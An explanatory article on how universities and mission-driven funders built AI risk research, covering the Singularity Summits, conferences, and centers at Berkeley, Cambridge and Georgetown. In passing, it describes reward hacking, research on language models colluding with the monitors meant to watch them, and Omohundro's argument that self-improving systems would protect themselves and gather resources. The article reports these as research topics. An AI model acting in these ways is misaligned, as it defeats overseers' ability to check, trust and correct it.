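# Partnerships between universities and mission-driven organizations in AI risk research

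## Who the partners are and what each brings

In August 2016 the University of California, Berkeley opened the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a research group led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that studies how to keep advanced AI systems in line with human wishes. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization in San Francisco, funded the launch with $5,555,550 over five years. In its grant notice, *UC Berkeley Center for Human Compatible AI 2016* (2016), the funder said an academic center could help establish AI safety research as a field.

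Since the mid-2000s, universities have formed many partnerships with mission-driven organizations, which are foundations, donor-funded nonprofits and advocacy groups that support research to advance a stated cause. Together, the partners hold events, run research centers and train students on the risks of advanced AI. Some outside partners worry mainly about human extinction, others about harms AI already causes. Companies also pay for university research. Carrillo (2026) reported in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* that the chipmaker will give British researchers $50 million of computing power a year for five years. Company funding is a useful comparison but a separate subject, because companies have products to sell.

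### The ideas behind the partnerships

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the concept in the early 2000s and applied it to AI at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sets out the usual argument. As AI systems become more capable, they will take longer sequences of actions toward distant goals without supervision. Those goals may conflict with human interests, because designers already find it hard to specify what they want, and almost any goal gives a system some reason to accumulate resources. A powerful enough system could then do irreversible damage.

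AI safety is research meant to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI without academic training. They credit a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning the philosophy into a technical agenda. The paper's five problems include reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers intended, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check.

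Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that any project aimed at reducing harm from AI should count, including work on bias and privacy, but they find that safety researchers often reserve the label for work on catastrophes caused by future systems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews the field's literature and finds a much wider range of motives than existential risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries influence who collaborates with whom and whom politicians treat as an expert.

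AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated power, has a mostly separate community and separate funders. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields took firm shape from the mid-2010s, and AI ethics acquired its own conferences. It also has its own university partnerships. For example, Emory News' *Mellon Foundation awards Emory $1.8 million to expand ethical AI research* (2026) describes a grant that will help support a network of AI researchers in Atlanta.

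The two camps disagree about priorities. Many people in AI ethics regard extinction as a speculative worry that draws talent and money away from people whom AI is hurting now. People on the engineering side often reply that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to guide changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the resulting divide. They gathered 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keyword, and mapped who had written with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp. That figure probably overstates the separation, since about half of the same authors had work that matched keywords from both fields. The study also left out preprints, where much AI safety work first appears.

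Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, was an early backer of AI safety. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, describe how its organizations rank causes by their importance, their tractability, and how much other donors neglect them. Malaria nets and deworming pills did well by these standards. Longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in present choices, helped AI risk rise in the rankings. If a catastrophe would prevent all future lives, even a small reduction in its probability can rank above a proven medical treatment. Some members distrust these calculations, including one who gives mostly to malaria charities and told the researchers that the large expected values were "kind of like magic numbers".

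### The main outside partners

The oldest of the organizations is the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and that it turned to the dangers of such AI in 2005. It co-hosted a summit at Stanford in 2006. Its ideas developed alongside those of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and terms that the two institutes promoted, such as "alignment", are now standard in the field. Critics have objected that only a minority of the people at either institute had a background in technical AI research.

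The Future of Life Institute is an advocacy nonprofit that also makes grants. Its 2015 open letter on AI helped bring the subject to larger donors' attention. TerraSwarm (2016), the blog of a university research center, lists the institute among the first backers of Russell's group at Berkeley, along with the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder.

Coefficient Giving, which announced its change of name from Open Philanthropy on November 18, 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In the announcement, it said it had helped the couple give over $4 billion across all causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 list whose compiler calls many of the numbers best guesses, estimates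 that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 through 226 grants, compared with $60 million from the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy. The bulletin forecasts that Coefficient Giving will spend about $1 billion in 2026.

This funder was sceptical at first. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, declined to recommend a grant to the Singularity Institute, although he shared many of its most controversial views. Taillandier and colleagues report that he admitted knowing little about AI and looked instead to people who should know more, few of whom endorsed the institute. He thought a group with rare insight should be able to turn it into "impressive achievements/affiliations". By 2015 he had changed his mind about the risk, partly because of the open letter and Bostrom's book. He had also concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

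That second conclusion largely explains the Berkeley grant. A funder who thinks the subject is urgent but finds no field to consult has a reason to help create one. This is usually called field-building, which means deliberately creating a research field by recruiting people, setting agendas, founding organizations and directing money.

### The exchange and its risks

A university first brings its reputation, which can help a new subject gain legitimacy, meaning acceptance as a proper part of science by people outside it. AI safety had little legitimacy for a long time. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics wrote off work on alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion.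 A post at a well-known university does not answer such doubts, but it makes a researcher's work harder to dismiss without reading it.

The university also has libraries, students who can earn degrees on the subject, and academic appointments, some of them permanent, that can keep a researcher working on the subject after a grant runs out. Its charitable status lets donors claim tax relief, though this matters less to a partner that is itself a charity.

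The mission-driven organization brings money, especially for topics that public agencies hesitate to support. One computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that if he had moved into AI safety, he would have lost his funding and been able to support fewer students. The organization also brings a cause that attracts committed people, a network of researchers and other donors, and speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is too slow for work on the newest systems.

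Some universities now seek out such partners. In March 2026 Ohio State's foundation office held a seminar to introduce its faculty to two funders of AI research, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving. TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026) notes that Ohio State researchers had already received over $800,000 from Coefficient Giving for research on topics that include language models colluding with the systems meant to monitor them.

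Both partners take risks. The university may lend its name to claims that its own scientists reject, and it may come to depend on a donor who can withdraw. These risks depend heavily on the gift agreement, the contract that sets what the university may spend the money on and what say, if any, the donor keeps. Restricted funding must go to a named project or topic, while unrestricted funding gives the donor less influence over the work because the recipient decides how to spend it.

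The partner gives up control over hiring and pace, and may pay for scholars who end up disagreeing with it. If a professor simply relabels existing plans, the grant may also produce little research that would not have happened anyway. Staying outside the university has drawbacks too. The article in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that AI safety's separate world of nonprofits and web forums gained speed but lost outside scrutiny and the "inherited legitimacy" of academia.

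### Three forms of partnership

How much each partner commits depends on the form of the partnership. A joint event requires the least, and a hosted center, a research unit that legally belongs to a university but gets most of its money from outside donors, requires the most. Such a center needs repeated commitments. Open Philanthropy added $200,000 for students and postdocs at Berkeley, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019), and then $11,955,246 over another five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). Including the launch grant, the total is about $17.7 million.

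Grants and training programs fall between the two and vary most in size. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) alerted faculty to a single call, about global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI, with awards ranging from under $100,000 to over $1 million.

| Form | Duration | Cost | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Usually a day or a few days | Venue, travel and staff time | The hosts settle the program together; neither owes the other anything afterward |
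| Hosted center | Years, often in renewable terms | About $17.7 million from one funder at Berkeley | The university employs the staff; the donor decides whether to renew |
| Grant or training program | Months to several years | Under $100,000 to over $1 million in one 2026 call | The funder picks topics and recipients; the researchers run the work |

### How fields win acceptance

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn defined boundary-work as the way scientists attribute selected characteristics to science in order to mark off some other activity as non-science. They do this to extend their authority into territory that others claim, to exclude rivals by calling them "pseudo" or "amateur", and to protect their autonomy by blaming outsiders for bad consequences. One of Gieryn's cases is the dispute in early nineteenth-century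 Edinburgh over phrenology, the reading of character from the shape of the skull. Anatomists insisted that only specialists could judge a scientific claim. George Combe, the leading phrenologist, replied that anybody could, and wanted the standing of science for his religious and political reforms. Gieryn did not think that scientists who draw such lines act in bad faith. Having a motive for drawing a line also does not show that the line is in the wrong place. The anatomists had a profession to protect, but they were right about phrenology. The same caution applies to professors who call AI risk fringe and to advocates who call it science.

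*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) defines such a movement as an organized, collective effort, lasting a limited time, to advance ideas that run against the norms of an intellectual field. *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), an interview, quotes the theory's four propositions. A movement is more likely to arise when high-status scholars are unhappy with their field's main tendencies. It is more likely to succeed if it has access to jobs, money and prestige, if its members have places to keep in touch with potential recruits, and if they frame their ideas to suit the concerns of the people they hope to persuade. The Berkeley center fits these propositions rather well. Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*) and has presented safety as a matter of basic engineering.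 The grant paid for research, and the university supplied the students. But a good fit with one case is weak evidence for a theory, and Frickel said in the interview that case studies do not yield general conclusions. AI ethics, which has its own conferences and foundation grants, fits about as well.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, conducted the interview, which appeared on the institute's website. He asked Frickel who might put the theory to practical use. Frickel described it as "something like a recipe" for changing the scientific landscape, though one still under development, and said the most obvious users were academics who want to redirect their own field. By the following year Muehlhauser was working at Open Philanthropy.

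## Jointly hosted events, from Stanford in 2006 onward

Different organizations can supply the host, money, speakers and audience for a joint conference. The university usually lends its name and a hall, while the outside partner often raises money and does much of the organizing. Afterward somebody has to publish the talks, and each partner is free to describe the event to donors, journalists and possible recruits. Because the arrangements are often informal, partners can later give different accounts of whose event it was, as happened with an early event at Stanford.

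### The Singularity Summit at Stanford

The Singularity Summit at Stanford, held in the university's Memorial Auditorium on May 13, 2006, was a free day of talks about machines that might exceed human intelligence. The "singularity" is a hypothetical point after which technological change becomes too fast or too strange to predict. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, had forwarded the official announcement to a mailing list a month earlier. The host was the Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches Stanford students about the relationships between people and computers. The six co-sponsors were the Singularity Institute; Clarium Capital Management, the hedge fund of the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel; KurzweilAI.net, the website of the inventor Ray Kurzweil; a student transhumanist group; a biotechnology company; and a design studio. Boing Boing's *Singularity Summit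 at Stanford this Saturday* reproduced the host's invitation, which listed a second Stanford host, the Center for the Study of Language and Information.

Stanford had already held an event on the subject without an outside partner. In April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organized a free symposium there on whether machines would outstrip people, and Kurzweil spoke at it. All the listed sponsors, including the Symbolic Systems Program, were at Stanford. Hofstadter chose the question and the panel himself, whereas a mission-driven nonprofit did much of the work for the 2006 event.

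According to Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* (2011), the institute also completed a $200,000 fundraising drive in February 2006, with Thiel matching other donors' gifts up to $100,000. One stated use of the money was organizing the summit. How much Stanford spent is unclear, but its visible contributions were the hall, a university web address and the time of Todd Davies, the program's associate director, who served as a press contact.

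It is also unclear who chose the speakers, several of whom had ties to the co-sponsors. Kurzweil gave the keynote, Yudkowsky spoke, and Thiel moderated alongside Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director. By 2011 Kurzweil sat on the institute's board, and Thiel and two of the speakers, Bostrom and Christine Peterson, were advisers.

The program did include sceptics. Hofstadter spoke second and asked for much more rigorous discussion. The environmental writer Bill McKibben, who opposed the technologies, appeared by video link from Maine. Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, was probably the speaker best placed to connect the subject to current AI research, but he mostly described the robotic car with which his team had won a desert race. In *Is the singularity near?*, a blogger who attended rated Hofstadter's and Thrun's talks among the three most valuable, but noted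 that Thrun said little about the singularity itself. The blogger added, "so far I can't see much 'science' in these ideas".

Three days before the event, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, complained in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006) that no speaker was likely to argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. Hibbard wrote that Bostrom had discussed regulating nanotechnology and biotechnology but not, as far as he knew, AI, and that Kurzweil seemed pessimistic about controlling anything smarter than its makers. He also wrote that Yudkowsky had "contempt for any regulation" and that McKibben wanted to prohibit the technologies altogether. Hibbard considered James Hughes, who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the obvious advocate for regulation and could not see why the organizers had left him out.

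Hibbard asked only that the organizers include the view in the program, not that they agree with him. His complaint seems fair, because the speakers disagreed widely about whether the singularity was likely or desirable but left out an obvious question about what governments should do. However, Hibbard was relying on statements the speakers had published in advance, so somebody may have raised regulation on the day. A correspondent suggested that he submit questions to the summit, and he did.

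The organizers cared about who got credit. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on a blog about extending healthy life, originally described the institute as "the principal driving force behind the event". Emerson wrote in to say that this was only partly accurate, because "it's a Stanford event organized by the Symbolic Systems Program". In the comments, he said the institute would have to develop contacts, awareness and "legitimacy", among other things, before it could hire and fund gifted researchers. A small nonprofit gains more legitimacy from speaking at a Stanford event than from renting a hall there. The San Francisco Chronicle's preview, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, matched Emerson's account by calling the institute a co-sponsor.

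Accounts of who was behind the summit changed over time. In a post from the day of the summit, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, Kurzweil's publicist credited Emerson with leading the effort with Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, Emerson (2007) wrote that few scientists knew about the central issues, "which is why I have created the summit". MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a later web page, lists the institute, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders and Stanford as the site of the first conference. The page also has recordings of the 2006 talks, including the introduction by Davies, Emerson and Thiel.

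These accounts can all be true, because a university program can formally host an event that someone else conceived and mostly organized. But the institute stressed Stanford's role when it needed an audience to take the event seriously, and its own role once it had a series to promote.

In December 2012 Singularity University (2012), a training organization that Kurzweil had co-founded, announced that it had bought the summit and the institute's brand. In the first paragraph of its press release, it credited the institute with founding the summit. It credited Kurzweil and Thiel further down and did not mention Stanford. The institute put most of the proceeds into a fund for a research team.

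### Summits without a university host

The institute organized the 2007 summit alone, at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco, and charged $50 for tickets. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, counted about 600 people. Attendance estimates for the 2006 event at Stanford range from 1,300 to more than 1,800, although that event was free and lasted only one day.

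Money became more important once the institute was on its own. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of the institute's tax filings, puts the cost of the 2007 summit at $101,577. A newspaper article reposted by Chess Daily News reported that Thiel was helping to pay for it, and he gave the institute $125,000 that year. In *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that the earlier summits had succeeded with the media but not as fundraisers. Ticket prices then rose steeply. Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, reported more than 800 people at the New York summit, including two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London. A weekend ticket cost $498. By early 2011, the institute told GiveWell (2011) that the summit was slightly profitable, so attendees were now paying for an event that donors had once subsidized. High ticket prices tend to select people who already find a subject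 important.

Academics continued to take part after the summit lost its university host, and the program remained as critical. Hughes, whose absence had puzzled Hibbard, spoke in 2007 and suggested that if AI proved as dangerous as nuclear weapons, perhaps only governments should own it. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted that progress was accelerating everywhere, since the world economy had grown at a fairly steady rate for a century. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a keynote and, according to IEET's *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, preferred to think of the singularity as a period of gradual change. Later programs included the philosopher David Chalmers and the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Melanie Mitchell.

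The institute could no longer present the summit as a university's event. Emerson's 2007 announcement instead quoted Hofstadter's remark at the first summit, at Stanford, that it would be "hugely irresponsible" for scientists not to examine the question. Hofstadter had been asking for scrutiny, but in an advertisement for the next summit his words looked more like an endorsement.

Myers also spoke to Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who had not attended. "Nobody I work with at Berkeley or elsewhere has ever mentioned it," Rabkin said of the singularity. Rabkin was only one student, but Berkeley would open Russell's center seven years later. The summits were already drifting away from AI, and the 2012 program had talks on personal genomics, viruses and the history of violence.

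### The Oxford conferences

At Oxford, the host and the mission-driven partner were largely the same. The Future of Humanity Institute was part of the university but had a donor's money and its own mission, so no outside organization had to partner with Oxford to use its name. The main account of the institute's conferences is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Sandberg (2024), a long-time member who warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

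The first conference, in 2008, covered global catastrophic risks, with AI as one topic among several. Yudkowsky was among the speakers. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited a book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in the same period. Sandberg regards the conference as an important milestone in building an academic community around such risks.

The Winter Intelligence Conference of January 2011 was the institute's first meeting explicitly about AI. Attendees received an early manuscript of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he had started in 2009 when a chapter on AI in a planned work about existential risk grew too large. Demis Hassabis spoke for DeepMind, which he had just co-founded. Sandberg writes that the conference coincided with the institute's turn toward AI, but not that it caused the turn. The institute hired its first two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel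 Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

In December 2012 Oxford hosted the annual conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can. Immediately afterward, the Future of Humanity Institute held a second Winter Intelligence meeting, on the impacts of such systems. Researchers who wanted to build general AI and researchers who worried about it were therefore in Oxford the same week. The organizers planned to publish selected papers in an academic journal, which the summits in California and New York had not offered.

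The Singularity Institute also used this meeting, offering $1,000 for the best paper on designing safe general AI. The winner was Hibbard, who had criticized the institute in 2006. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the institute also welcomed him as a research associate. An outside organization can thus influence an academic conference for little money by rewarding work on the question it cares about, without choosing the speakers.

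Philosophy and Theory of AI, held in September 2013, had the most conventional academic program. Sandberg gives much of the credit for the AI conferences to Vincent Müller, a philosopher who had come to Oxford through a program on the effects of future technology. Stuart Russell gave the 2013 keynote, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett attended. Less than three years later, Russell was running the center at Berkeley. The keynote shows that he was already willing to discuss the field's long-term questions with this group, but not that the conference prompted his interest in safety.

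### Puerto Rico, Asilomar and recent series

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, convened meetings in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and at the Asilomar conference grounds in California in January 2017. Unlike the 2006 event at Stanford, these had no university host. The institute controlled who attended by inviting the guests, who included academics and people from AI companies. Their presence gave the meetings the standing that a host university would otherwise have supplied.

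Each meeting also led to a document. The Puerto Rico participants backed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and within days Elon Musk donated money for research grants. At Asilomar, the participants voted on draft principles for AI, and the institute kept the 23 that at least 90 percent of them supported. The vote is a good measure of agreement among the guests but a much weaker one of opinion among AI researchers, because the organizer chose who voted.

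The newer series divide the work differently. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a nonprofit with Russell as its president, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 at the headquarters of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. It held the second a year later at UNESCO, also in Paris. Scientists set up the nonprofit themselves, and intergovernmental bodies provide prestigious venues. The association's name also appeals to both the safety and ethics camps, which rarely write papers together.

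The International Dialogues on AI Safety are much smaller. Through them, the Safe AI Forum, another nonprofit, brings together senior scientists from China and Western countries to agree on public statements. It works with local partners, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory for the July 2025 meeting. Having a Chinese host matters politically as well as scientifically, since a statement from a purely Western meeting would carry less weight in Beijing. In both series, organizers publicize their venues and speakers much more than their travel budgets, so hosts are easier to identify than funders.

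### Did events create the field?

People who credit these meetings with creating AI safety can point to ideas discussed at them, though those ideas could also have spread through print. At the 2007 summit, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, which is now a standard part of the case for taking AI risk seriously. Norvig also spoke there, and the next edition of the AI textbook he wrote with Russell cited both Omohundro and Yudkowsky on the dangers of AI. Omohundro and Yudkowsky had published their arguments by then, so Norvig and Russell could have found them without a conference.

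Alternatively, the events may have mostly gathered people who were already persuaded. Just after the Stanford summit, LaBlogga (2006), in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, described the speakers as many of the key people already known in the movement, working in isolation and without a shared vocabulary. Hibbard's case also fits this reading, since the institute recruited him after a conference, but he had been arguing six years earlier that designers should build AI that does not want to harm people. Members of the Future of Humanity Institute had also discussed AI risk for years before they held a conference on it.

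A later survey by Müller and Bostrom allows a rough comparison between conference audiences and leading AI researchers. They polled people who had attended the 2012 general AI meetings in Oxford, people who had attended the 2011 Philosophy and Theory of AI conference in Thessaloniki, and a hundred of the most cited authors in AI. The median year by which respondents gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance was 2040 for the Oxford group, 2048 for the Thessaloniki group and 2050 for the highly cited authors. The Oxford group therefore expected it sooner than the leading researchers did, while the Thessaloniki group's estimate was close to theirs. However, fewer than a third of the highly cited authors replied, and these estimates don't show how worried any group was about AI.

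The audience at Stanford was less friendly than one might expect. Dick Lepre, who wrote about the summit for Daily Kos, was "stunned" by how many of the speakers and listeners feared the technology. Another blogger, quoted in a Fight Aging! roundup, complained that the speakers with "the most reactionary views" got the most applause. Free admission and a university hall had evidently attracted people who did not share Kurzweil's enthusiasm. Some of this fear may have suited Yudkowsky, who was warning that things could go very badly, but there is little sign that the doubters went on to do research.

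By its own account, the Singularity Institute had spent twelve years largely on "movement-building", through the summits, an online forum and other programs. It said this had produced a community of supporters and a pool of researchers it could hire if it had the money. The claim comes from a fundraising appeal, and it does not separate the effect of the summits from that of the forum, which was free and open every day. Still, a claim to have recruited people is easier to believe than a claim to have convinced the AI profession. Overall, the events seem to have helped people who already had some interest find one another, and to have converted few others.

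A meeting can still matter to a field without changing anybody's mind. John McCarthy organized the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name. At a symposium fifty years later, according to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006) in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, he said that the workshop had mattered more as a symbol of AI's establishment as a field than for its results, which he had not expected. The Stanford summit never had that role for AI safety, and the institute eventually sold the word "singularity" along with the conference. The Puerto Rico meeting came closer, because its open letter gave well-known researchers something moderate to sign and helped change Karnofsky's mind about the risk. The letter could have circulated without a meeting, although it might have started with fewer eminent signatures.

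## Donor-funded research centers inside universities

A hosted center can open only after several people agree, and almost any of them can block it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge is a useful example because it has disclosed some of its setbacks as well as its successes.

### Finding a donor and signing the agreement

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was founded in 2012. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* names three founders: the philosopher Huw Price, who held the university's Bertrand Russell chair; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and the astronomer Martin Rees. Tallinn also provided the first funding. In an early funding update, CSER announced gifts from Matt Wage, an effective altruist working in finance, and Victoria Elenowitz, an investor who had previously worked with Cambridge's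 fundraising office. Their gifts would pay for a year of workshops, publicity, networking and grant writing, partly to find larger donors.

That search was slow. The European Research Council, which funds academic research for the European Union, ranked a CSER proposal highly but turned it down in the final round. The first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*. The next month, a three-year project began under Price's direction with a $2,744,668 grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. According to the foundation's project summary, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, the project was meant to produce papers and practical guidance, but also a much larger community of scholars, technologists and policymakers who know about such risks, so the foundation was paying for field-building as well as research.

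Researchers may also need permission to ask for money. Fundraising offices often decide who may approach a wealthy graduate, so that two departments do not make competing requests. Some foundations make universities choose among their own staff. The Leverhulme Trust, which funds research centers for up to ten years, accepts one application per institution, and the University of Oxford's *Leverhulme Research Centres* announced an internal competition for the 2021 round. According to the University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027*, Glasgow planned to pick its candidate well ahead of the trust's June 2027 deadline. At a large university, colleagues probably reject most ideas for a Leverhulme center before they reach the trust.

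A willing donor and the university negotiate a gift agreement. It normally covers the purpose of the money, the payment dates, the reports the donor will receive and what happens if the center closes early. Many universities have a committee that can refuse a large gift because of its source or conditions.

Some grants require matching money, so a center may need a second funder to commit before it can use the first one's grant. In 2018 the Isaac Newton Trust, which supports research at Cambridge, awarded £668,145 over five years toward CSER's salaries. The Trust's *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018) notes that most recipients in that round had to supply matching money, usually from an outside source.

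### Choosing a home, a director and staff

The university must also decide where to put the center. A department can offer students, courses and a route to permanent posts, but its head may refuse a center whose subject seems marginal. A center above the departments can draw on all of them, although it usually has few teaching posts of its own. Russell runs his Berkeley center in the computer science faculty, where students can work on safety while earning an ordinary doctorate. CSER also studies volcanoes, pandemics and nuclear war, so no single department was an obvious place for it. The Newton Trust made its 2018 award to the School of Arts and Humanities, a large group of Cambridge faculties, on CSER's behalf. CSER now belongs to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which Cambridge launched in November 2023 and which contains three research centers, according to the institute's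 *About* page.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) grew partly out of CSER. Staff at CSER and a Cambridge humanities center developed the proposal, but CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) announced CFI as a stand-alone center. The funder's rules may help explain the separation. *Restricted Call*, a notice about the Leverhulme scheme from the Cambridge data science center C2D3, states that new centers should not duplicate existing work on a comparable scale. If the same rule applied in 2015, expanding CSER would have been harder to fund.

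CFI received £10 million, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015). In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) described a ten-year center led by Price and the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani, with branches at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Russell led the Berkeley branch and opened his own center there eight months later. The grant therefore supported several groups that already knew one another and gave them a broader subject than extinction.

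Recruiting a director is harder when the job depends on a grant, because candidates may turn down a post that could soon end. In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute recommended $1 million for CSER. It reported in *University of Cambridge* (2023) that its recent support had allowed the center to pay a director for five years. Without that support, it said, CSER could not have recruited Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, who took up the post that month.

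Connelly stayed for about a year and a half before accepting a vice deanship at Columbia. The job notice for his successor, CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), offered an initial one-year term, full or part time. It is unclear why the term was so short, since the earlier funding was supposed to cover five years. The duties included raising money and leading efforts to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University", so the new director would have to argue for keeping the post. By the summer of 2025 the political theorist S.M. Amadae was in charge, and CSER was seeking a part-time assistant for her on a 12-month contract.

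University rules limit what a donor's money can do for staff below the director. Cambridge sets pay bands, so a donor cannot simply offer researchers the salaries that AI companies pay. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026), a job notice from April, offered £31,236 to £46,049 for a CSER post. The money came from UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, but the contract was still temporary. Universities are usually reluctant to promise a job beyond the end of the grant that pays for it, whoever the funder is.

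### Covering overhead and winning renewal

Overhead is the share of a grant that a university takes for buildings, libraries, accounting and other shared costs. Foundations often pay less of it than governments do. Suppose a university calculates its overhead at 50 percent of direct costs, and a foundation agrees to pay 10 percent. If a center spends $1 million a year on salaries and other direct costs, the university is left $400,000 short each year. The finance office may therefore object to a grant that others at the university welcome.

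The Leverhulme scheme has a similar problem with staff time. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026) warned its academics that the trust expects large contributions in kind. Judging by earlier calls, a center could claim at most a third of a full-time post to replace its leaders' teaching, and only for three of the ten years its director would need time for the work. The host department has to cover the remaining classes or pay somebody else to. Partner departments can also lose money, which gives their heads a reason not to join the bid.

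Near the end of a grant, the donor reviews the work and decides whether to fund more. Templeton World Charity Foundation funded a second CSER project on global risks and described the first as a successful pilot. Open Philanthropy also renewed its support for Russell's center. A donor can withdraw by letting the grant expire. The university can also close a center even if its staff want to continue, as Oxford did with the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.

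### Centers built on other concerns

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in early 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, about ten times the grant that launched the center at Berkeley. CSET studies how AI and other new technologies affect national security and writes mainly for policymakers. It is part of Georgetown's School of Foreign Service in Washington, many of whose graduates work in government. The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run a research agency for the US intelligence services, so he brought government contacts rather than a long academic career.

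Foundations concerned with present harms also looked for university partners. In January 2017 a group of donors announced a $27 million fund for research on AI in the public interest, which became the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman each promised $10 million. The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism, promised $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta promised $1 million each. Two years later, Open Philanthropy alone gave CSET about twice the fund's total.

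The initiative was mainly an agreement between two existing centers, the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, rather than a new center. Both already had buildings, directors and staff, so the donors could skip several steps that had delayed CSER. The fund could also give money to organizations outside the two universities. The drawback was that neither host depended on the initiative, so both could return to their other work when it ended.

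Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017 to study the social effects of AI, including bias, working conditions and threats to civil liberties. At the time, Crawford also worked at Microsoft Research and Whittaker at Google. The institute built ties with several of the university's schools and raised money from technology companies and foundations, including the MacArthur Foundation. Like CSER, it had founders with outside careers, several funders and a subject that crossed departments, but the two centers focused on very different harms. AI Now has since become an independent nonprofit.

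| Center | Founded | Founders | First funder and amount | Place in the university | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | Huw Price, Jaan Tallinn, Martin Rees | Seed gift from Tallinn; later $2,744,668 from Templeton | Above departments, now in a joint institute | Open, with a new director since 2025 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | Funded 2015 | Price and Zoubin Ghahramani, with partners at three other universities | Leverhulme Trust, £10 million | Same joint institute | Open, with its own teaching staff |
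| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 2016 | Stuart Russell | Open Philanthropy, $5,555,550 | Computer science faculty | Open, after two further grants from the same funder |
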